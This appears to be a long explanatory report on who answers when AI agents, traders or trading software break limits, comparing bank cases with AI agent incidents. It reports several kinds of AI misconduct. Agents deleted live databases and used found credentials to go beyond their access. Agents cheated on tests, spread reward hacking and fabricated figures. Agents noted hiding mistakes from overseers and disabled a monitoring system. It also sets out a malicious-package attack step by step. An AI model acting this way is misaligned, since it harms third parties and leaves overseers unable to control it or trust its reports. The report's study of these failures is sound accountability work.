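Arbel and colleagues make the fullest case for penalizing the agent itself. They imagine that the law could punish only Wal-Mart when one of its employees went on a murderous rampage. Wal-Mart cannot screen or watch its staff closely enough to prevent every attack, but the employee knows what they are planning and can choose not to do it. AI agents also make many decisions that nobody reviews, and watching every one would cost more than the agent saves. They argue that the law therefore needs some way to penalize agents as well as their owners.

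They propose an "algorithmic corporation", which humans own but agents run. It would hold money and computing power in its own name and sign each of its actions with a digital certificate. Since agents need resources for almost any goal, paying damages would leave the agents in charge with less to pursue theirs. This would give them a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. Corporations that chose badly would run out of money. This is an ingenious answer to the problem of the twins, because the penalty falls on shared resources and nobody has to identify the guilty copy.

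It is still only a proposal, and it doesn't suit an employer's own agent well. The payments agent spends the company's money, so a fine on its budget is a fine on the company, and a smaller budget would probably leave more invoices unpaid. Arbel and colleagues also argue that any attempt to govern agents directly will fail without thick identity. Companies do not have this for their agents, so by that reasoning they cannot yet discipline an agent as they would a clerk.

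Others would extend responsibility to agents more cautiously. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a bundle of obligations that society can assign separately, which could help when an agent with no owner causes harm. Burgess thinks responsibility could include agents where tracing it to a human is impractical, but he leaves ultimate responsibility with the owner. Both situations should be rare inside a company, because the company issues the credentials and keeps the logs. If it finds an agent that nobody owns, it should find out who allowed that.

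### Giving an agent responsibility for safety

An agent can have a responsibility in a more modest sense, as part of its job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such responsibilities by giving the same tasks to single agents and to teams. In each team, a project manager divided the work into eight parts, and eight coders did one part each. All nine agents ran on the same Anthropic Claude model.

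In one task the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety target meant treating at least 27, at an average cost of at least $1,445. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

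With three of the five models, teams caught a much smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and about 35 points for two others. With the remaining two models, teams' share was one and five points lower. The researchers ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times.

They attribute the difference mainly to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data and less likely to discover that it missed patients. Those that did discover this were less likely to try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. This is another case of the problem of many hands, here among copies of the same model.

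Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points over the ordinary team, though the effect was uneven across models. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points and made it more consistent.

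The same combination worked best when agents built a news recommender and had to weigh page views against misinformation. The gap was smaller there, and diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of it for only one model. Every agent was a Claude model, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

A company that runs several agents on its payments could reasonably assign one of them to check each payment as a whole and give it the power to stop the payment. The instruction that made everyone responsible failed, which is a good reason not to rely on a general reminder. The safety lead in these experiments faced no questions and no penalty, so its clear job and its authority seem to have been enough. The results therefore support assigning roles to agents, but they provide no evidence that an agent can answer for how it performs one. If the lead misses a bad payment, somebody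 on the staff still has to explain why the company relied on it.

### How cheating spreads

Roles matter less if agents learn from each other that a rule is negotiable. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most running the same OpenAI model. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code was faulty, so correct code would fail it. Agents were instructed not to write code to get round the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time.

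Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of their teammates' work, which an automatic check marked as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% of agents cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. But the choice of model mattered a great deal, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

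One experiment came close to disciplining an agent in front of other agents. Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and that the cheater had been penalized. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, so most agents still copied the cheat. Because the line reported both a correction and a penalty, we can't tell which one reduced the copying. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Removing the offender would not have helped much, because other agents could still read its method in the record.

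Many agents wrote that the earlier acceptance showed the approach was allowed. Vaid gives more weight to the experiments that changed only the label on the cheat, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its behaviour.

Ending a session seemed to help. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. Dismissing a copy can therefore work if it picked up the habit in its own session, but not if the habit comes from something every copy reads.

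Warnings from honest agents worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record marked as accepted. By approving 14 of the payments agent's breaches after they happened, the finance manager may have created a similar record. If the agent can read the payment history, it will find 14 large payments that went out alone and were approved. The comparison is a guess because all of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, but the company can test it cheaply.

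Vaid's experiments show that what agents see other agents get away with can influence them more than the written rule. They do not show that an agent can be accountable, because no agent had to justify its conduct to anyone and the only penalty was a line in a file. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and giving honest agents a way to get an acceptance reversed. Somebody at the company has to write those tests and decide what stays in the record.

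## Who answered when bank traders and trading software broke limits

People and software have broken limits at banks and brokers for decades. When the loss is large enough, a regulator investigates and publishes its findings, often including who received which report. The investigations into a trader at UBS in 2011 and an order-routing program at Knight Capital in 2012 give a rough idea of who answers in each case.

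### Kweku Adoboli at UBS

Kweku Adoboli worked in London for the Swiss bank UBS, on a desk that traded exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are baskets of investments bought and sold like a single share. In 2011 the desk's limits on its net exposure to the market were $50 million overnight and $100 million during the day. Adoboli went far beyond them, mainly with futures on share indexes, which are bets on whether a whole market will rise or fall. The bank found out on 14 September and lost $2.3 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2012) from the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor.

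Adoboli hid his positions by making them look hedged. Net exposure is the difference between what a desk has bought and what it has sold. If a trader buys $500 million of futures and also records an invented sale of $500 million, the risk system shows a net exposure of zero. UBS's system let him book invented futures trades against a counterparty called "internal" without anyone having to record the other side. He also booked genuine trades late and invented ETF trades with distant settlement dates, which postponed when payment was due.

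UBS, like most banks, had three lines of defence, and all three had seen signs of trouble. The first is the business that takes the risk, which at UBS included the operations staff who settled its trades. The second is the finance, risk and compliance staff who monitor the business, and the third is internal audit.

The desk openly broke its limits four times between 23 June and 15 July. On one of those days its supervisor congratulated the desk on its profit but made clear that it needed permission to exceed the limit. On two others nobody took any particular action. The desk's revenue had risen from $9 million in the whole of 2010 to $52 million in the second quarter of 2011, and its managers did not ask how. In April a manager in the United States had taken over supervision from one who sat near the desk, but the report on late, cancelled and amended ETF trades still went to the old supervisor.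 The equivalent report on futures did not work until 26 August, and then it went only to the traders.

In the second line, a junior controller accepted Adoboli's requests in August to suspend $1.6 billion of profits and losses from the desk's figures. A month-end check found a discrepancy of 209 million Swiss francs, and a risk committee concluded that no money was at risk. Internal audit had noticed in June 2010 that supervisors did not always receive the reports they needed. But it graded the problem as medium, so the board's committees did not hear about it, and auditors could close it without testing whether the fix worked.

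The FSA concluded that because nobody disciplined the desk for breaking its limits, those in charge were not actively discouraging or penalizing risk-taking. It did not measure how much this contributed to the loss. Still, the supervisor reacted like the finance manager who approved 14 of the payments agent's breaches after they happened.

Several people and the bank itself then faced consequences. A jury convicted Adoboli of two counts of fraud by abuse of position and acquitted him of four counts of false accounting. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2015) records concurrent sentences of four years for one fraud and seven for the other. Oswald Grübel, the bank's chief executive, resigned ten days after the discovery, and the two co-heads of its equities business followed in October.

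The FSA fined UBS £29.7 million, after a 30% discount for settling early. Burroughes (2012), in *FSA Fines UBS, Swiss Regulator Keeps Bank Under Watch*, reported that UBS also faced restrictions on risk-taking at its investment bank and a ban on new acquisitions there. UBS took back bonuses it had already paid and withheld half the deferred pay of the employees concerned, which together came to more than £34 million. The FSA counted this discipline in the bank's favour, but its notice names only Adoboli, so an outsider cannot tell from it which supervisors lost money or what each had failed to do.

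### The eighth server at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight wrote new code for the router to support a New York Stock Exchange scheme that began on 1 August 2012. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg.

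Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In late July 2012 a technician copied the new code to the router's servers but missed one of the eight. Nobody checked, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

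When the market opened, the flag triggered Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, the function kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had mistakenly bought a net $3.5 billion of some shares and sold a net $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

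Knight had warnings too. Before the market opened, one of its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff could see a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order, and the monitoring screen did not display the limit.

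The firm also had no procedure for when its technology staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market. The staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg as well.

The SEC censured Knight, fined it $12 million and made it hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The case was the first under the 2010 market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of trading directly on the markets (SEC, 2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. In its order, the SEC sanctioned only the firm and did not name the technician or say whether Knight disciplined anyone.

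The market access rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify every year that the firm's controls comply with it. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates with a similar mistake.

Before the chief executive signed the certificate, Knight's staff had mostly listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so better wording in the certificate would not have prevented the loss. The chief executive had a duty to certify but poor information to rely on, and the company received the only penalty for the defective certificate.

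### Whether software failures leave individuals unpunished

The two cases suggest, but are too few to establish, that individuals face consequences when a trader breaks a limit while only the company does when software breaks one. The cases differ in more than the use of software. Adoboli deceived his employer, whereas Knight's technician forgot a server. A trader who had mistyped an order would not have gone to prison either. The cases also come from different countries, and both regulators were writing about a firm's breaches, so they did not need to decide how much each manager was to blame.

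The cases are better evidence of how warnings fail to reach anyone who will act on them. Even here the sample is skewed, because regulators seldom write at length about errors that cause no loss. But the British bank Barings, which collapsed in 1995 after its trader Nick Leeson hid his losses, followed a similar course. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* (Spinellis, 2026) recounts that the inquiry blamed managers for failing to understand the work they had delegated, separate duties, set up controls and act on warnings. Leeson effectively ran both the trading and the back office that recorded it. An agent that pays invoices and also prepares the month-end check on them would be in the same position.

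The fine on Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, shows that individuals can be held responsible when software fails. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) attributes TSB's technical problems, which affected 1.9 million customers and took about eight months to resolve, mostly to configuration, capacity and coding. The PRA fined Abarca for how he had satisfied himself that the supplier was ready. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless, and it acknowledged that he had been instrumental in postponing the move to the new platform once already.

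The supplier, SABIS, belonged to the same Spanish group as TSB, and Abarca had run SABIS's Spanish company before he joined the bank. On 5 April 2018, about two weeks before the move, SABIS wrote that it was confident the platform would be ready. Some tests were still unfinished, and SABIS was relying on assurances from its own suppliers, some with caveats. To some extent the letter expressed good intentions rather than facts. Abarca told the board in a single paragraph that it could rely on SABIS's confirmation, and the board's papers did not include the letter. Services already moved to the platform had run into problems, but he did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could cope.

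| | UBS, 2011 | Knight Capital, 2012 | TSB, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | A trader hid positions above his limits | A router ran old code on one server | A new banking platform failed after launch |
| Cost | $2.3 billion trading loss | More than $460 million trading loss | £32.7 million in redress to customers |
| Regulators' fines on the firm | £29.7 million | $12 million | £48.65 million |
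| Punishment of a named person | Adoboli, seven years in prison | None in the SEC's order | Abarca, fined £81,620 |

Unlike Knight, TSB had a document that set out in advance who was responsible. Abarca's statement of responsibilities under the SM&CR covered the bank's technology and the design and management of the move, so the PRA did not have to find out who had written the faulty code. This suggests that whether an individual answers for a software failure depends at least partly on whether someone assigned the responsibility beforehand. Knight had a named certifier, but no individual was sanctioned, so the regulator must also have the power to act against the named person and choose to use it.

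Abarca's fine was 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, less the 30% discount for settling. UBS took more than 400 times the amount of that fine from its own staff. The comparison is crude, because the UBS total came from an unknown number of people. But the UBS case shows that an employer can penalize staff without waiting for a regulator if it has deferred enough pay and its contracts let it take the money back.

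### How a bank would classify an agent's breach

Bank regulators treat all three failures as operational risk. The Basel Committee, the international body that sets standards for bank regulation, defines this as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. The definition includes legal risk but excludes damage to reputation and bad strategy. The Committee sorts losses into seven types of event:

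- internal fraud;
- external fraud;
- employment practices and workplace safety;
- clients, products and business practices;
- damage to physical assets;
- business disruption and system failures;
- execution, delivery and process management.

Internal fraud includes acts intended to get round company policy, so Adoboli's trading clearly belongs there. Knight's loss could go under system failures, because the software malfunctioned, or under execution, because someone loaded it incorrectly. The £14,200 payment is harder still to classify, because its category depends on what led to it.

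| How the payment came about | Likely event type | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk told the agent to split the invoice into two payments below the limit | Internal fraud | People |
| A fraudster hid an instruction to pay in the text of the invoice | External fraud | External events |
| An engineer entered the wrong limit | Execution, delivery and process management | People or processes |
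| The approval system crashed and the agent carried on without it | Business disruption and system failures | Systems |
| The agent had the rule and the facts, and paid anyway to clear the queue | No good fit; probably execution, which includes errors in operating a model or system | People, processes and systems together |

The last row would trouble a risk manager. If a clerk had done the same thing, the bank would ask whether the clerk meant to get round the rule, and might record internal fraud. Asking an agent the same question is unlikely to produce a useful answer. But "system failure" is misleading too, because every component may have worked as its maker intended.

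People and software both contributed to the failures at UBS and Knight. Adoboli could not have hidden his positions without software that accepted one-sided trades, and the router could not have gone wrong without a technician, a missing procedure and 97 unread emails. But investigators could say where the person's part ended and the program's began. That is much harder with an agent, which interprets an instruction in ordinary language, chooses how to carry it out and then does so. An agent can repeat a mistake as fast as the router and explain a discrepancy as fluently as Adoboli, who told his managers in August that he had been too busy to book certain trades properly. They told him in writing that this was unacceptable but did not properly investigate.

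The category the bank chooses can decide who has to answer for the loss. The bank will probably question the technology department first if it records a system failure, and the clerk first if it records a human error, so each may prefer the other category. A sensible rule is that the agent's accountable owner answers for the loss whatever the category, and that the record lists the instruction, the permissions, the model version and the missing data as separate causes.

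The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which regulates national banks in the United States, also prefers the existing risk categories. In its framework of 4 November, the OCC tells bank examiners not to treat AI as a distinct type of risk, since AI can add to operational, compliance or credit risk. It also advises looking at what a system can do rather than how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents.

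### What a loss record leaves out

Banks record their operational losses to spot patterns and judge how much capital they need. The Basel standard calls for ten years of data, with the amount, the dates, any recoveries and a description of the causes. It lets banks leave out losses below €20,000, so a bank that had paid the £14,200 invoice might never record the loss.

A more serious gap is that a company learning only from its losses will miss breaches that lose no money. The 14 earlier payments without approval were for genuine bills, and UBS's desk made a profit on at least one of the days when it broke its limit. A company needs to log every breach of an agent's limits, including the profitable ones, and have someone outside the business read the log.

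Root-cause review is meant to turn such records into changes, but Knight's review of a 2011 loss was too narrow. In October of that year, the firm used invented data to test its disaster recovery. One desk was still using the data when real trading began on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then limited the system involved to market hours, made it stop quoting prices after a trade, and added an item to a checklist. These repairs were reasonable, but Knight did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders. The SEC criticized the firm for making changes that would prevent only an exact repeat of the problem.

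After the £14,200 payment, the equivalent would be to stop the agent from paying that one supplier, or to connect it to the warehouse, without changing any other agent's access. A broader review would check which agents can spend money, and whether their limits block payments or are only instructions. Knight's $2 million limit was closer to an instruction, because the firm depended on someone noticing the breach and acting.

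### Owners, certifiers and kill switches

The rules on automated trading deal with this more directly than most company policies on AI do. Besides the chief executive's certificate, the American market access rule requires controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look erroneous or duplicated. Firms must review these controls at least once a year. In 2017 FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, also began requiring the people mainly responsible for designing or significantly changing a trading algorithm to register.

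After leaving the EU, Britain kept a 2018 EU standard that requires a person designated by senior management to authorize each new trading algorithm and each substantial update. The standard also requires firms to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all their outstanding orders. Under the SM&CR's certification rules, firms must certify each year that the people who approve trading algorithms are fit for the job. Had Knight faced these requirements in 2012, somebody would have had to approve the new code and the firm would have needed a quick way to withdraw its orders, but the approver might still have missed the eighth server.

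Rules on model risk, the risk that a bank relies on a faulty or misused model, also cover ownership. Under the PRA's principles, which took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital, a senior manager should be responsible for the whole framework for managing model risk, and each model should have an owner. These are supervisory expectations, so they leave a bank more room for judgement than the trading rules do.

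American guidance became looser in April 2026, when the OCC and two other federal regulators replaced the model risk guidance that had applied since 2011. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new version excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. Even for the models it covers, examiners will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that general expectations about governance and risk management still apply to agents. But those expectations do not specify who should own an agent.

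The OCC's November framework fills part of the gap. Following an executive order, it uses "super intelligence" to mean what US law has called artificial intelligence. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes its suggestions. A bank's board and senior management may identify an accountable executive and an owner for each use of AI, and keep a complete inventory. A person who monitors a system that acts without prior approval should have both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. For more autonomous or consequential uses, a bank may also test how it would suspend the system and operate without it.

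The word "may" matters because the framework guides examiners and, as Morrison Foerster notes, creates no enforceable standard. An American broker's order router and a bank's payments agent could each move large sums before anyone noticed a mistake. At the end of 2026, the router has to operate within binding limits that the broker's chief executive certifies, while it is therefore mostly up to the bank whether its agent has an owner and a tested off switch.

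A company outside finance can use the stricter arrangement for its own payments agent. The accountable owner would approve each change to the agent, including a new model from the supplier, and someone else would check that the change had reached every copy. A senior manager would certify the controls each year, after a review of both the existing controls and what could go wrong. The staff on duty would follow written instructions on when to switch the agent off, so they could act without first working out the cause.

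## Who answered when companies' AI agents caused incidents

Regulators investigated UBS and Knight Capital in detail and published their findings. Public accounts of AI agent incidents come mostly from the press and the companies themselves, so they have more gaps. Several of these companies both develop and use AI models. When OpenAI or Anthropic gives one of its own agents a task, it is in the position of an employer, because it decides what the agent can access and what it must not do.

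### Coding agents with too much access

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit when it deleted his live database, even though he had told it not to change anything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized publicly, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. Replit then began separating test databases from live ones automatically, so an agent working on one could not damage the other.

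Amazon, by contrast, blamed user error rather than AI for a failure involving Kiro, its own coding agent, saying someone had set up access controls incorrectly. Press reports in February 2026 linked Kiro to a disruption the previous December at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. Engineers had let the agent make changes, and it deleted and rebuilt an environment. This caused an interruption of about 13 hours to a service customers use to track their spending.

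"User error" is an odd name for that, because an engineer who gives an agent an instruction does not usually decide how much access the company's systems allow. The label risks turning the engineer into a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure they had little control over. Amazon's remedy was to require a colleague to review access to live systems, which suggests the problem was wider than one person's carelessness.

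The deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, had a similar cause. According to Brinsa, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment in late April 2026 when it ran into a credential problem. It found an access token for PocketOS's cloud hosting in a file unrelated to its task and used the token to delete a storage volume. The volume held the live database, and the backups were stored close enough to be deleted too. The deletion took about nine seconds and required no confirmation.

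Afterwards the agent produced a written confession listing the principles it had violated, and most headlines described an AI gone rogue. The confession is poor evidence of why the data was deleted. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but it had also left a token the agent could use to delete live data, and the cloud platform did not require a second step. PocketOS and the platform could have fixed these gaps regardless of what the agent was inclined to do.

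*Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) describes an AI agent at Meta that posted unsolicited advice on an internal forum in March 2026. The events that followed gave engineers access to systems they were not authorized to see. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi conclude that the AI itself was "the failure mode", since no outside attacker took part. But a forum post cannot change anyone's permissions, so presumably a person or another system acted on the advice, and somebody at Meta could have been asked why that was possible.

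### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

OpenAI blamed its model's behaviour for a breach in Australia, and an executive then flew to Sydney to answer for it. In June 2026 the company was training and testing an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products and was not intended for release. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics.

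Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident, largely from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

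OpenAI later published a statement, much of which Gibson (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*. According to the statement, while looking for the original figure, the model ran commands on the service, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records, but wrote that it "took actions that we had not authorised it to take". The company's review also identified activity on the websites of three other agencies. At one of them, the Victorian Department of Health, agents had found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system.

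The breach did modest damage, and much of the anger came from how OpenAI handled it. The company's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but OpenAI did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, 29 days later, when it emailed an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Agency staff saw the email the next afternoon during a daily check and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Australian government added to the delay, as the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email arrived.

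According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI waited because it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. The delay did not achieve that. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but less than three weeks later its public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

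Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee on 6 October. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that he began with an apology and said OpenAI had learnt "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. Bot Mutiny also relays a Guardian report that Altman had met Australia's acting prime minister earlier in September and had not mentioned the breach, which leaves open whether he knew about it by then.

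The hearing met most of Bovens's definition of accountability. Kwon explained what had happened, politicians questioned him, and the government could impose consequences on the company. But he answered as OpenAI's representative, and nothing in these accounts suggests that he had run the tests or decided when to send the email. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that when the committee asked why the notice had gone to a technical inbox, Kwon replied that "people were thinking about this as a technical situation". In the reported exchange, he did not say who those people were. Abarca, by contrast, had to answer for a job that his statement of responsibilities had given him.

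OpenAI used the term accountability more loosely in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It wrote that one way it intended to "take accountability" was to work with Australia on how developers and governments should identify, disclose and respond to such incidents. This work may be useful, but it doesn't require anyone to explain the 29 days.

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly. It was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would add monitoring during training. Gibson's account also includes new network restrictions.

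The apology did not end the matter, although Thompson found that such gestures often do in politics. The government set up a task force and, in November, announced plans for an AI safety regulator (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026) and for a duty on AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, 2026).

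### How Anthropic changed its explanation

Anthropic first blamed human error for a group of incidents, then two months later put much more weight on its models' behaviour. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs for similar incidents. It reported the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

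In these tests, a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside company, built the tests that went wrong. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a wrong setting had left the connection open, and neither company noticed until July.

Three models attacked real organizations as a result. Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real.

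Claude Mythos 5 went to greater lengths to publish malicious software on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers download code. A document in its scenario told new staff to install a PyPI package that didn't exist, so the model decided to publish a malicious one under that name. It needed an email address to open an account and a phone number to get the address. It tried to find money for a number, failed, and eventually found a free email service. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.

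Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package would be a real and unacceptable attack if this were the real internet. It then reasoned that it must be in a simulation, partly because the systems' date was 2026.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of the incidents. It notified Irregular and the affected organizations on 27 July, though it had trouble reaching one of them. It described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning the fault was mostly in the software and arrangements around the models. It attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular but said that, in the spirit of blameless review, it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

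This was generous to the vendor and probably encouraged both companies' staff to be frank. It also meant the public account did not identify who at either company was responsible for checking the connection before the tests began.

In September Anthropic withdrew its description of the models' part in the incidents. It had relied on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly referred to a simulation, and it now regretted making such strong claims on that evidence. Its researchers had since restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the run and changed what it could see. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a rebuilt version of the test, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

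Anthropic concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment, or behaviour that departs from what their developers intend. These were recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. Anthropic's explanation rests on better evidence than the earlier one because it comes from experiments rather than the agent's account of itself.

The two explanations are compatible, however. Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. But it is also true that none of the instructions specified which systems the models could attack. A clerk whom nobody had told about the £10,000 limit would have a good defence at a disciplinary hearing. Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase a boundary as an order not to use the internet, rather than as a statement that the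 internet is unavailable (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

Investigating the models' behaviour also led back to people's decisions. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks, especially ones a model can complete only by cheating, contribute to recklessness. By the spring of 2026, its staff were producing training tasks faster than its systems could vet them. During a freeze that began in April and lasted about a month, it found problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed accurate automated warnings as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in training for longer. Anthropic has not shown that these problems caused the July incidents, and it found no single root cause.

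Anthropic also agreed to let METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, investigate. METR can read the transcripts and interview employees, whom Anthropic has allowed to share confidential information. It can publish a judgement, but it cannot penalize anyone.

At the Sydney hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company would have told the government about a breach "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic did act that quickly once it had found the three incidents, but the earliest had happened in April. In August it found a fourth, from January, that its first search had missed.

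### Misconduct that OpenAI published

People familiar with the investigation said OpenAI also noticed the Hugging Face breach late, well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the two companies later attributed much of what went wrong to small operational mistakes that gave agents internet access, and to tasks so difficult that agents resorted to cheating.

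In another case, OpenAI knew about the problem and kept quiet. Its agents had been using DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, to swap tips on cheating in the tests OpenAI was giving them (Fortune, 2026). According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the agents had made more than 15,000 edits, and OpenAI had known for weeks before a group of researchers published the evidence. The company explained that the incident was "similar to the ones we'd shared".

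That is a weak reason for an employer to give. The forum's operators had not suffered the earlier incidents, and repetition makes a breach more worrying. The 14 unapproved payments in the finance department were also similar to each other.

The criticism led OpenAI to publish rules for disclosing its agents' misconduct, along with six cases. Forlini (2026) summarizes them in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. Several were straightforward breaches of instructions or access rules:

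- Agents that had permission to use only local files uploaded them to public websites so that other agents could read them.
- An agent looking for earnings figures for a California county used exposed credentials without authorization. It still could not find the figures, so it made them up.
- Agents used an internal software repository to exchange progress reports and requests for help.
- A model that needed a web source for an answer it had worked out itself uploaded a file and cited that.

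In the other two cases, models wrote notes during training for their own later use. One model reminded itself 27 times not to be subservient to humans. Another repeatedly left notes about hiding mistakes from the person overseeing it. In October, OpenAI disclosed further cases in which agents had interfered with the system that monitors them for misbehaviour, as Rao (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*.

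These disclosures are useful, and few employers publish anything comparable about their staff. But the disclosures describe what the agents did, and Forlini's summary of the California case does not identify who left the credentials exposed or who should have noticed that the agent was using them. The rules are also voluntary, so OpenAI decides which cases to publish.

### Seven incidents compared

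The table leaves out Meta's forum incident because the published account does not give the company's explanation. "Consequence" means something that happened to the company or its staff because of the incident.

| Incident | Rule broken | Explanation given | Person or role named | Known consequence | Change made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | An order to change nothing | The deletion should never have been possible | Chief executive, who apologized | Refund offered to the customer | Separate test and live databases |
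| AWS and Kiro, December 2025 | Limits on access, which someone had set up wrongly | User error | An engineer, unnamed | None reported | A colleague reviews access to live systems |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Written safety rules | A "rogue" agent, in most headlines | None | Loss of the live database and backups | None reported |
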